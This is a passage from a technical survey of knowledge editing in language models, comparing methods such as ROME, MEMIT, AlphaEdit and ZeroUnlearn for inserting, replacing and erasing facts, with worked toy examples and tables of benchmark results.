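The ordinary insertion gives N the right answer but damages A, whose output is now almost evenly split between Paris and Rome. B is unaffected because its key does not overlap with N's. Part of the damage to A comes from the choice of C. A and B do not use the third direction, and lowering its weight in C from 1 to 0.1 would leave A at about (0.95, 0.09). With λC equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would move N only halfway, to (0.3, 0.5), and do half the damage to A.

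If the update is restricted to the third direction, in which the keys of A and B have no component, A and B keep their answers exactly. N's key has a component of 0.8 in that direction, so the required change is (−0.6, 1) divided by 0.8, or (−0.75, 1.25). AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the update, so in such a small example it would fall short of the target, but A and B would still keep their answers exactly.

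Replacing A's answer cannot work this way, because A's key has no component in the third direction and changes there don't affect A's output. The update has to alter the first column of W. N also uses that column, so N's output shifts from weakly favoring Paris to weakly favoring Rome, even though the request did not mention N.

Erasing A also alters the first column, but no output of this small layer stands for "I don't know". A zero target makes the output for A (0, 0), which gives Paris and Rome the same score and so amounts to an even guess. In a full model, a zero output means only that this layer contributes nothing at that token, and the other layers can still produce the old answer. An editor could use a refusal target instead, but the calculation would then be an ordinary replacement. Hase and colleagues treat fact erasure as one of several variants of the editing problem, which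 differ from the standard one in their input, target or objective.

In this example, an insertion can use unused directions, a modification has to change directions already in use, and an erasure has no obvious target. In a real model, the boundary between insertion and modification is less clear, for two reasons.

An insertion may concern a subject that the model already knows. In the Wikidata comparison by Ammar Khodja and colleagues, new relations for existing subjects were more common than facts about new subjects. ROME's key depends only on the subject, so adding a fact about a known person changes the output for a key that is already in use. This can alter the model's other facts about that person, depending on how well the search for v* preserves them.

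A known subject's key may also extend into nearly free directions. AlphaEdit produces the requested answer for almost all edits in CounterFact, which contains only replacements, which means many of these keys must have a usable component there. The edit then cancels the old answer without removing the weights that support it. Similarly, in the toy insertion, the first column of W still pushes N towards Paris by 0.6, and the third column pushes it back by the same amount. This is harmless for an insertion, but an erasure done this way would leave the original association in the matrix.

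### ZeroUnlearn

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, adapt the calculation to erasure. Their objective replaces the old answer with a neutral one and also requires the layer's new output to have nothing in common with its old output. Let K₁ now contain the keys of the facts to erase, M the layer's old outputs for them, and V₁ the neutral outputs that should replace them. By default, the neutral output makes the model end its reply without an answer. ZeroUnlearn minimises

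‖MᵀW′K₁‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖²

The term ‖MᵀW′K₁‖² is zero when the new outputs are perpendicular to all the old ones. The next term brings the new outputs close to the neutral ones, and the last term keeps the outputs for a large sample of other keys close to what they were.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add something to W, whereas ZeroUnlearn multiplies W by another matrix, W′ = DW. D contains a projector Q that removes every direction occurring in M, which makes the first term exactly zero. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, Q = I − UUᵀ. Lin and colleagues then derive

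D = Q(S + W)Wᵀ (W(T + I)Wᵀ)⁻¹

where S = V₁K₁ᵀ + WK₀K₀ᵀ combines the desired outputs with their keys, and T = K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ describes how strongly the keys use each direction.

AlphaEdit's projector restricts which keys an edit affects, while ZeroUnlearn's restricts what the layer can output for every subject. Suppose the toy layer had another subject E, with the key (0, 0, 1) and the answer Paris. The rows of W would be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Erasing A with ROME and a zero target would leave E's answer intact. ZeroUnlearn would remove the direction (1, 0) from all outputs, so E would lose Paris too. More generally, if W gives two subjects the same output, DW also gives them the same output, whatever D is. Real outputs have thousands of dimensions and reflect more than one object, so the outputs for two subjects with the same answer usually overlap only in part.

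The projector also removes more directions as the number of facts grows. For larger sets of facts, Lin and colleagues therefore propose a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, that adds a change to W and uses AlphaEdit's projector to protect other keys. An exact solution would require inverting a *d*² × *d*² matrix, where *d* is the size of the layer's output, so they approximate the solution by gradient descent.

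The main method was tested on ten random sets of 50 facts, and the variant on 1,000 facts. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen-3 with 4 billion. The facts came from CounterFact, from a set of factual questions called ZsRE, and from MQuAKE, whose multi-step questions were split into single facts. The erasure score is the average probability of the old answer, so lower is better. For CounterFact, the score on neighbours measures accuracy on other subjects with the same true answer. For example, if the edit removes the fact that Paris is in France, the model should still place Marseille in France.

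These are the averages for Qwen-3 after the erasure of 50 facts, in percent:

| Method | Old answer, CounterFact | Old answer, paraphrased | Accuracy on neighbours | Old answer, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

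ZeroUnlearn gave the old answers the lowest probabilities of these methods, but its advantage on CounterFact was small, and it lost about a quarter of the accuracy on neighbours. ROME hardly changed anything, although in its own paper's experiments it could make a model give almost any new answer, so its poor result here probably reflects the set-up of this comparison more than the formula. Gradient ascent, the usual baseline from machine unlearning, removed most of the old answers but left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

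Accuracy on neighbours fell, as one would expect from a projector that removes part of a shared answer. With the 3-billion-weight Llama, it was 20.6% after 10 facts were erased, 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000. Other causes may contribute, since AlphaEdit, which has no such projector, also reduced this accuracy from 20.6% to 15.7% at 1,000 facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD reduced it to 12.4%, while lowering the probability of the old answer from 22.1% to zero.

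On other data, the models kept most of the knowledge that ZeroUnlearn was meant to remove. It lowered Qwen-3's score on ZsRE by only about a sixth. On the easiest level of RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge, it lowered the smaller Llama's score from 39.7% to 35.7%. Making a layer's new output perpendicular to its old one evidently does not stop the rest of the model from producing the answer. ZeroUnlearn edits only three feed-forward layers, and other layers can contribute the same fact.

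Lin and colleagues also compared neutral targets on the smaller Llama. On CounterFact, the average probability of the old answer fell to 0.4% when the target was to end the reply, 1.0% when it was "I don't know." and 0.2% when it was "Hello." Accuracy on neighbours was 14.9%, 16.4% and 14.9% respectively. The erasure score measures only the loss of the old answer, so "Hello." can score as well as "I don't know."

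## Adding a fact the model lacks

ROME can make a layer output a new answer for a name absent from the model's training data, but a useful insertion requires more. The model must lack the fact before the edit, which depends on what that model has learned. If the subject can have several objects, the edit must preserve those the model already outputs. The model's outputs should also reflect the new fact's consequences, which requires the model to contain some information about the people and things the fact mentions.

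If a model already knows who Rishi Sunak is, adding the fact "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak" can also let it answer where the Prime Minister was born or whom he married. If the added fact instead names Eleanor Sterling, an invented politician, the model can reuse what it knows about the office, such as the official residence, but it has no other information about her. Even after a successful edit, it can only guess her birthplace or university. Adding an unknown person to a model therefore means adding several facts about that person.

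### Early comparisons of insertion and modification

The benchmark by Cohen and colleagues inserts recent Wikidata facts and modifies others by giving random or popular subjects a false object. It tests six kinds of consequence. The examples in the table assume that someone has added Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The scores are percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 XL after MEMIT edits and for GPT-3 with the new fact stated in the prompt.

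| What the model should get right | GPT-2, recent | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, popular | GPT-3, recent | GPT-3, random | GPT-3, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 21.8 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 30.3 | 30.5 | 45.2 | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 46.2 | 49.8 | 21.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
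| The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 92.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 20.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 56.8 | 36.2 | 24.3 | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 58.0 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

The recent facts had the highest average of the three sets with GPT-2 and the second highest with GPT-3, so these results don't show whether adding a fact is easier or harder than changing one. The sets also differ in other ways. The recent facts are true, while the modifications are false, and the Wikipedia pages of the popular subjects had about 7,400 views a day, compared with 190 for the subjects of the recent facts.

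A bigger problem is the choice of questions. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and they discarded questions that relied on facts the model lacked. Discarding those questions left 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. A subject the model knew nothing about would lose most of its questions, so the benchmark largely leaves out the hardest insertions. The test of whether the old objects survive is also lenient, because naming any one of them counts as correct.

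In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) tested edited models by having them write articles instead of short answers. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model wrote one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower actually stands. A smaller model, trained mainly on GPT-4's ratings, then rated the articles from 1 to 7. One rating measured how well an article reflected the edit, and another measured how well it agreed with other true facts.

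With GPT-J and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the articles reflected new facts slightly better than counterfactual updates, which replace a true object the model held with a false one. However, the articles agreed less well with other true facts after an insertion. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked the surrounding knowledge it needed. That is plausible, but the cause may be the choice of subjects rather than the insertion itself. A model that lacks one fact about a subject probably lacks others, and it would make mistakes in the article even without an edit. The unedited GPT-J scored only 2.3 out of 7 for agreement with true facts about the subject.

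The comparison also rests on few updates. Rosati and colleagues counted only 8% of the edits in CounterFact as updates for GPT-J and 18% for Llama 2, although the dataset nominally contains only replacements. When they compared inserting a fact with correcting a false answer, the result was mostly reversed, and insertion did less harm to other facts. They describe all these differences as small.

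More recent work confirms that editing a single association rarely updates the facts that follow from it. It also suggests that much of the problem comes from the training text, which can be improved.

### Varied text and background stories

Training on one sentence mostly teaches a model to repeat that sentence. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, 247 in all, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". One version of the training repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, situations in which the fact mattered, and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

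They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grade required the right conclusion, while a lenient grade also accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact. After repeated training, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on the strict grade than on the lenient one, which means they often recited the fact without being able to use it. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

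More repetition, with 192 training steps instead of 24, brought no consistent improvement on questions that required the model to use the fact. But training on 24 different examples that only restated the fact or asked for it reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The training text therefore doesn't need to spell out the fact's consequences, as long as the wording varies.

Varied wording still cannot supply missing information about a new person. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) presents each new fact as part of a story written by another language model, Gemini 3. One invented person, Eleanor Sterling, was born in York in 1978, read history at Durham, worked for BP, and served as Chancellor before winning an election for the Conservatives, according to her biography and a made-up news report. Everything in the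 story except Sterling is already part of the knowledge of the model being edited, so that model has something to connect her to.

The training uses two copies of the same model. First, the model generates questions that depend on the new fact, such as where the current head of the British government was born. The teacher copy answers them with the story *c* in its prompt. The student copy usually sees only the question *q*, and training adjusts it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' probabilities for a response *r*:

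D( p_teacher(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ p_student(*r* | *q*) )

This quantity is zero only if the student, without the story, gives every response the same probability as the teacher does with it.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on FictBio, a dataset in which most edits put invented people into real positions, such as head of a government or a company. These are the scores for Qwen3 with 32 billion weights when it answered without writing out its reasoning, in percent:

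| Method | Direct questions, rephrased | Multi-step questions | Questions that need two or three new facts | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 76.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 80.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 88.4 |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 90.4 |

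Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit gave the requested answer to over 90% of the original direct questions, but almost never used the new fact in multi-step reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning closed most of that gap. Training on multi-step questions added only about 5 points on the standard multi-step test, but helped more when a question combined several new facts. When Qwen3 trained this way could reason in writing, its score on these combined questions rose to 99.0%, compared with 84.4% after teacher-student training on direct questions. Every method lowered the locality score, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, from the unedited model's 97.0%.

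When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare facts, edit success and portability fell for all three methods they tested this way. They found that bare facts sometimes led the teacher to write in its reasoning that the user's fact conflicted with the real world but that it would go along with it anyway. A student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. The prompts may explain part of this effect, because only the one for bare facts told the teacher that the new information superseded what it knew.

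The new people in FictBio are invented, so the model has no earlier associations with them, though the dataset is not a pure test of insertion because an invented Prime Minister displaces a real one. The results differ from those for edits that contradict what the model has firmly learned. On a dataset with edits such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, the method scored 89.0% on multi-step questions when the model gave only an answer, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case the model produced the new fact in its reasoning, labelled it fictional and returned to the old one. On FictBio, reasoning caused no such fall. Training the student on the teacher's full reasoning raised the score on the contradictory edits to 83.0%, but on FictBio it did worse than training on answers alone.

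### Adding to a list

A well-known subject causes a different problem when it can have several correct objects, such as a person's siblings. ROME uses one key per subject, so if an editor adds two siblings in turn, the second edit does nothing to preserve the first.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, edit the whole list at once. Suppose a model gives Europe and Asia as the continents of the Roman Empire, and someone wants to change Europe to Africa. The edit target is then the set {Africa, Asia}, instead of the single object Africa. SetKE pairs the wanted objects with the model's current predictions so that the total probability of the pairs is as high as possible, using a standard procedure for assignment problems called the Hungarian algorithm. It then searches for an internal state that makes

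−log P(*y*₁) − log P(*y*₂) − …

small, where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the wanted objects. As in ROME, a further term preserves the model's description of the subject, and a weight update like MEMIT's then writes the result into several layers.

The sum explains why editing the objects together should help. If the wanted objects share all the probability, the sum is smallest when they share it equally, so each of three objects gets a third. An edit towards a single object instead takes probability away from the others.

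Wei and colleagues built a dataset, EditSet, in which every subject has at least three objects for the same relation. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, edit success on the original wording was 95.9% for SetKE, 75.3% for ROME and 61.1% for MEMIT, while locality was about 54% for all three. After 7,500 edits to GPT-J, edit success was 90.1% for SetKE, 80.5% for ROME and 67.5% for MEMIT, and locality was 53.8%, 39.2% and 47.7%, respectively. Some of SetKE's benefit comes from giving the editor the complete list of objects. When they joined the objects into one long answer, MEMIT's edit success on GPT-J rose from 67.5% to 82.3%, although its locality fell from 47.7% to 40.3%.

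These experiments changed one set into another, so they are only indirect evidence about adding a single member. An editor could add a member with SetKE by including the old members in the target set, but would first have to find out which ones the model holds. The reported scores cover the requested objects, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, but do not separately measure whether old members remain after an addition.

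### How long new facts last

Each time a model is trained on a new fact, the update changes the weights that hold earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. After the last update, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when each fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when each had been taught with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

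In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training text separately for each stage. The result depended on how they trained the model on the later facts.

| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

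The percentages are strict accuracy on the first fact at the end, across 24 different first facts and three runs. Teaching the first fact well did not protect it from careless training afterwards.

Keeping successive updates in separate directions did not clearly help either. O'Neill and colleagues penalized overlap between updates, which reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so there was little to remove. The penalty is also a weaker protection than AlphaEdit's hard constraint.

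Varied examples may work partly because they change the weights less. Training on a repeated sentence produced a larger net change over the same number of steps, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Adding twenty facts with varied examples still lowered average accuracy on 100 unrelated questions, covering mathematics, general knowledge and formatting, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, found much more durable memories. They inserted five deliberately absurd facts, one at a time, while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary instructions. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each fact had 200 phrasings and four to six keywords, such as "Uranus" and "79", and they tested whether the model predicted those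 keywords in the text. It still did so 10,000 steps after the fact had last appeared. Even after only ten presentations, it still predicted some keywords that much later. Overall, they report that the memories lasted for tens of thousands of steps.

They also prepared a mundane version of each text, with the same keywords in sensible positions, and a version with the words in random order. The model forgot both much sooner. They conclude that models best remember facts that are neither fully consistent with prior knowledge nor completely random.

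The study used only five facts, so its result is suggestive at best, and its mundane texts poorly represent ordinary insertions. One is about scientists who study sponges to find new medicines. A model would have almost nothing to learn from it, whereas it would have to learn a new but unsurprising fact such as a politician's date of death. The study therefore doesn't show that models quickly forget all new facts that fit with what they have already learned.

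The results of Sun and colleagues and those of O'Neill and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both used strange facts, but in the Qwen3 experiments the later training consisted of more strange facts, which competed as answers to the same kind of question. The measures also differed, and predicting a keyword in a familiar text is easier than answering a new question. O'Neill and colleagues saw this difference within their own model. Among repeated-statement facts for which every answer was wrong after twenty updates, the original sentence had typically kept 69% of its gain in log-probability from training. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained content from a later fact. The model may still have stored the earlier facts but been unable to retrieve them, although O'Neill and colleagues did not try to recover them.

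### Spill-over and hallucination

A new fact can also appear where it doesn't belong. After PaLM learned that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, it also gave 79 as their running speed and the distance they travel. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and it was much weaker after the mundane and jumbled texts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) extended the dataset to 1,320 texts. The probability a model assigned to a text's keywords before training predicted how strongly the text would affect unrelated answers. Two remedies reduced the effect by 50 to 95% while still allowing the model to learn. One adds intermediate text that leads up to the surprising statement, and the other discards part of each weight update.

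Training on many unknown facts can make a model less reliable in general. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the share of fine-tuning examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the ones that agreed with its knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly, so the harm is hard to avoid by training longer. The paper concludes that models acquire most of their facts in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

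Later work offers two explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a fine-tuned model, given a question it can't answer, imitates the answers it learned for unknown questions during fine-tuning. If those answers were confident statements, it answers confidently again. The paper also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in irrelevant contexts, the same effect as priming. It objects that earlier studies mixed different types of knowledge in training and tested mainly short questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of insertion.

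Given these findings, an insertion test should also include some questions that the model could never answer. Locality tests often use questions that it answered correctly before the edit, and a model could pass such a test and still have become more likely to invent answers to questions it can't answer.

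## Replacing a fact the model holds

To replace a fact, an editor has to teach the model a new answer, as in an insertion, and also deal with the answer it already gives. The old answer should stop appearing as the current one however someone phrases the question, and the consequences of the fact should change with it. If the old answer was once true, the model should still give it when someone asks about the past. The change of government in the United States in January 2021 affects these answers:

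| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the head of government of the United States? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| Who is the First Lady? | Melania Trump | Jill Biden |
| Who was president before the current one? | Barack Obama | Donald Trump |
| Who was president in 2019? | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| Who was First Lady in 2019? | Melania Trump | Melania Trump |

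After an edit that changes the US president from Trump to Biden, the model should no longer give Trump as the current president, but it should still give him as the president in 2019 and should now give him as the previous president. Dates became even more important when Trump returned to office in January 2025, because he is now the right answer for 2019 and 2025 but not for 2023.

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish between correcting and updating a model's knowledge. If a model has the wrong birthplace for someone, it needs a correction, and there is no reason to keep the old answer. When a country changes president, the model needs an update that keeps the old answer, which is still true of the earlier period. They argue that most editing research treats the two cases alike and ignores what happens to the old fact.

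Astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006, although Pluto itself had not changed. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who learned this remembered both the old and new classifications, along with the reason for the change. A model should likewise call Pluto a dwarf planet today and still be able to explain why a textbook from 1990 lists nine planets.

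### Whether the old answer survives the edit

Editing methods often score close to 100% on the standard test of whether the model gives the new answer, but the old answer can still return. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but goes back to the old one in certain contexts. In the paper's example, a Llama 3 model edited to name a new president named Joe Biden again when the prompt mentioned him.

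Researchers tested several editing methods by adding three kinds of text about the old answer, the one the model gave before the edit, to the prompt. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every ordinary prompt, but with the added text it gave the old answer in 35 to 73% of the tests, depending on the kind of text. The range was 38 to 62% for ROME and 37 to 53% for MEMIT.

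These figures probably overstate how often replacements fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that already met their definition of a superficial edit. Some of the effect may also be copying, since a text about Joe Biden makes his name more likely in an unedited model too. The name's return therefore need not come from a fact in the weights.

Measurements inside the model give some evidence that it stores the old answer. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject, but the old answer gained little there. In later layers, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Xie and colleagues report that particular directions in these heads' weights encode the old answer.

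Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, ran a test that doesn't depend on clues in the prompt. They looked for weights that every ROME or MEMIT edit relies on, using a mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask per model and method on 3,000 edits from CounterFact, then applied it to edits of other facts. The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3% of the matrix's weights. These are the results on the other facts, in percent:

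| Model | ROME: old answer more probable than new | ROME: same top prediction as before the edit | MEMIT: old answer more probable than new | MEMIT: same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 79 | 72 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 68 | 66 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one in at most 7% of cases. The mask also works for facts outside its training set, so it can't contain their old answers. That information must still be in the edited model.

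Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it too much. When they applied the mask before editing, edit success fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on this mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the edited answers averaged 0.866 after ROME. The evidence from Llama is weaker, because both averages were below 0.001.

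Suppression may also help explain why edited models miss the consequences of a new fact. If an edit changes only which name the model produces after "The president of the United States is", the model's other knowledge about the presidency still fits the old president.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the answers models gave before editing, without changing the edited weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns a short prefix that goes before any question. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With a prefix of numerical vectors, which requires access to the model's internal inputs, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07% of the test facts on average. A prefix of ordinary text achieved 49.0%.

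The prefix also transferred between editing methods, restoring 74 to 83% of the predictions when Baser and colleagues trained it on one method and tested it on others. Like the mask, a short prefix could not have stored the answers to 1,000 facts that were absent from its training.

But many of GPT-2 XL's restored predictions were probably incorrect, because the unedited model stated the right fact for only 21.7% of prompts. The prefix also raised the average accuracy of unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%. On a stricter measure, which required the reply to begin with the expected answer, their accuracy rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. This suggests that the prefix works partly by making a model answer directly, in addition to any effect it has on the edit.

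For MEMIT edits, the prefix reduced the measured contribution of the weight change by 64 to 87%. The reduction was similar whether or not the prefix recovered the fact, so the reduction cannot fully explain the recovery. Baser and colleagues note that recovering an answer does not prove that the old fact remains intact in any particular part of the model.

Even with these reservations, the mask and the prefix are good evidence that replacing an answer often leaves enough information to reconstruct the old one. This is unsurprising, since layers outside the edit can contribute to the same answer. Whether it is a fault depends on the purpose of the edit. A model still needs a former president's name to answer questions about history, but an edit meant to delete a private address should meet a stricter standard.

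### The old answer as history

A model may be unable to use information about a former president even if that information remains in its weights. Yin and colleagues tested this with ATOKE, a benchmark of 8,820 chains of facts built from the knowledge base YAGO. In each chain, the same subject and relation have different objects over time, such as the successive teams of a football player. The first edit in each chain replaces the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall with the next one. Yin and colleagues added an invented future fact to every chain so that even newer models would have something to learn.

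The questions either state a period, such as "from 2009 to 2017", or use a relative expression such as "previous". After one edit, GPT-J gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Current fact, with dates | Current fact, relative wording | Earlier fact, with dates | Earlier fact, relative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
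| MEMIT | 99.7 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| ROME with METO | 100.0 | 78.9 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 74.1 | 30.3 | 24.3 |

After ordinary editing, the model nearly always learned the new fact but could hardly ever answer questions about the earlier one. Yin and colleagues had checked that GPT-J could recall the starting facts, so most of this loss must come from the edits. When they made several successive edits to the same subject and relation, accuracy on all the earlier facts together fell below 0.3%.

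ROME's design may explain this. Text after the subject's name cannot affect the subject's key, so an edit to who is president of the United States adds the same signal whether the question later mentions 2009 or 2021. Yin and colleagues included dates in the edit prompts, but the standard procedure does not train the model to give a different answer for another date.

METO, the proposed remedy, edits both the old and the new fact with their dates. It also trains the model to predict the dates, for example "2017 to 2021" after "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from". METO raised accuracy on earlier facts considerably, but most answers about them were still wrong, and models edited with MEMIT became less accurate on current facts.

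Together with the evidence of suppression, these results suggest that an edited model may still contain the former president's name, revert to it when asked about the present, and fail to give it when asked about the past. After an ideal replacement, the model would give the new president's name for the present and the former president's name for the past.

How well a model connects facts with dates also depends on its original training. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models with 110 to 682 million weights on invented biographies. The training data for the smallest models covered 25,000 people, each with records from 2000 to 2024 in which details such as their employer changed over time. Some models were trained on each person's records in chronological order, others in random order. When the records included dates, models trained in chronological order answered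 well only about the most recent period in their training, while models trained in random order answered well about all periods.

Zhao and Zhu explain this by asking how much the year helps to predict a detail. Let *V* be the value to predict, such as an employer's name, *Y* the year, and *I* the combination of a person and a kind of detail. Then

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*)

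The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the year adds about the value once the person and the kind of detail are known. It is close to zero over a short stretch of chronological records because people rarely change employers from one record to the next, so the model can predict well without the year. In random order, two employers of the same person can appear close together, and the model needs the year to tell them apart.

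This suggests that a model is more likely to keep both of Pluto's classifications if it trains on both with their dates. METO's partial success also supports this, although METO adds the dates only after the original training.

### Why replacing takes longer than adding

Zhao and Zhu also compared how many training steps their models needed to replace a known person's latest detail and to add a fact about someone new. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones fixed. An update was complete when the new value became more probable than its strongest competitor. These are the typical numbers of steps for models whose training records included dates:

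| Model size | Order of training records | Steps to replace a fact | Steps to add a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million weights | Chronological | 53 | 37 |
| 110 million weights | Random | 73 | 52 |
| 350 million weights | Chronological | 55 | 32 |
| 350 million weights | Random | 90 | 57 |
| 682 million weights | Chronological | 54 | 31 |
| 682 million weights | Random | 87.5 | 54.5 |

In all 18 combinations of model size and training data, replacing a fact took between 1.4 and 1.9 times as many steps as adding one. Both kinds of update used the same models and training method, so the comparison is cleaner than in benchmarks that insert recent facts but modify random ones.

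Zhao and Zhu derived a formula that predicts the number of steps:

*N* ≈ *D*₀ / (*η A* ‖*g*₀‖₁)

*D*₀ is log *P*(old) − log *P*(new) before the update, so it is larger when the model is more confident in the old value. *η* is the learning rate, and ‖*g*₀‖₁ is the size of the initial gradient for the new value. Zhao and Zhu fitted the constant *A* once for all models. The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.91.

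Suppose a model gives a person's old employer a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.0001. Then *D*₀ is log 9,000, or about 9.1. For a person the model doesn't know, its best guess might have a probability of only 0.02. If the right employer again starts at 0.0001, *D*₀ is log 200, or about 5.3. If the gradients were equally large, the replacement would take about 1.7 times as many steps as the insertion. This invented example shows how confidence in an old answer can make a difference of the size that Zhao and Zhu observed.

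Models trained in chronological order needed 27 to 58% fewer steps to replace a fact than models trained in random order, mainly because their initial gradients were larger. However, the random-order models preserved history better.

Zhao and Zhu avoided much of this conflict by training a model on older records in random order and recent ones in chronological order. The model was highly accurate on both historical and current facts. Compared with a model trained on the same records in fully random order, it needed 16 to 44% fewer steps per replacement, and the updates damaged 5 to 57% fewer facts about other people. With AlphaEdit instead of LoRA, this damage fell by up to 63%.

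Researchers tried a similar approach on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-weight model that Google had trained on ordinary text. After a short extra stage of training on ordered records, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. To replace a fact, the original model needed 1.3 times as many steps as the model trained on ordered records, and a control trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many. Most of the other evidence comes from small models and invented biographies with regular wording, so the reduction in steps could be smaller for the varied text that language models are usually trained on.

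### Damage to unrelated facts

A replacement can also damage unrelated facts. Clemente and colleagues tested whether contradictory updates do more damage than new facts. They trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts and checked how many it still answered correctly after further training. In one version, it then learned 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing in the first set. In the other, it learned the same 1,000 new facts and then trained on statements that contradicted those 1,000 but did not concern the original 2,000.

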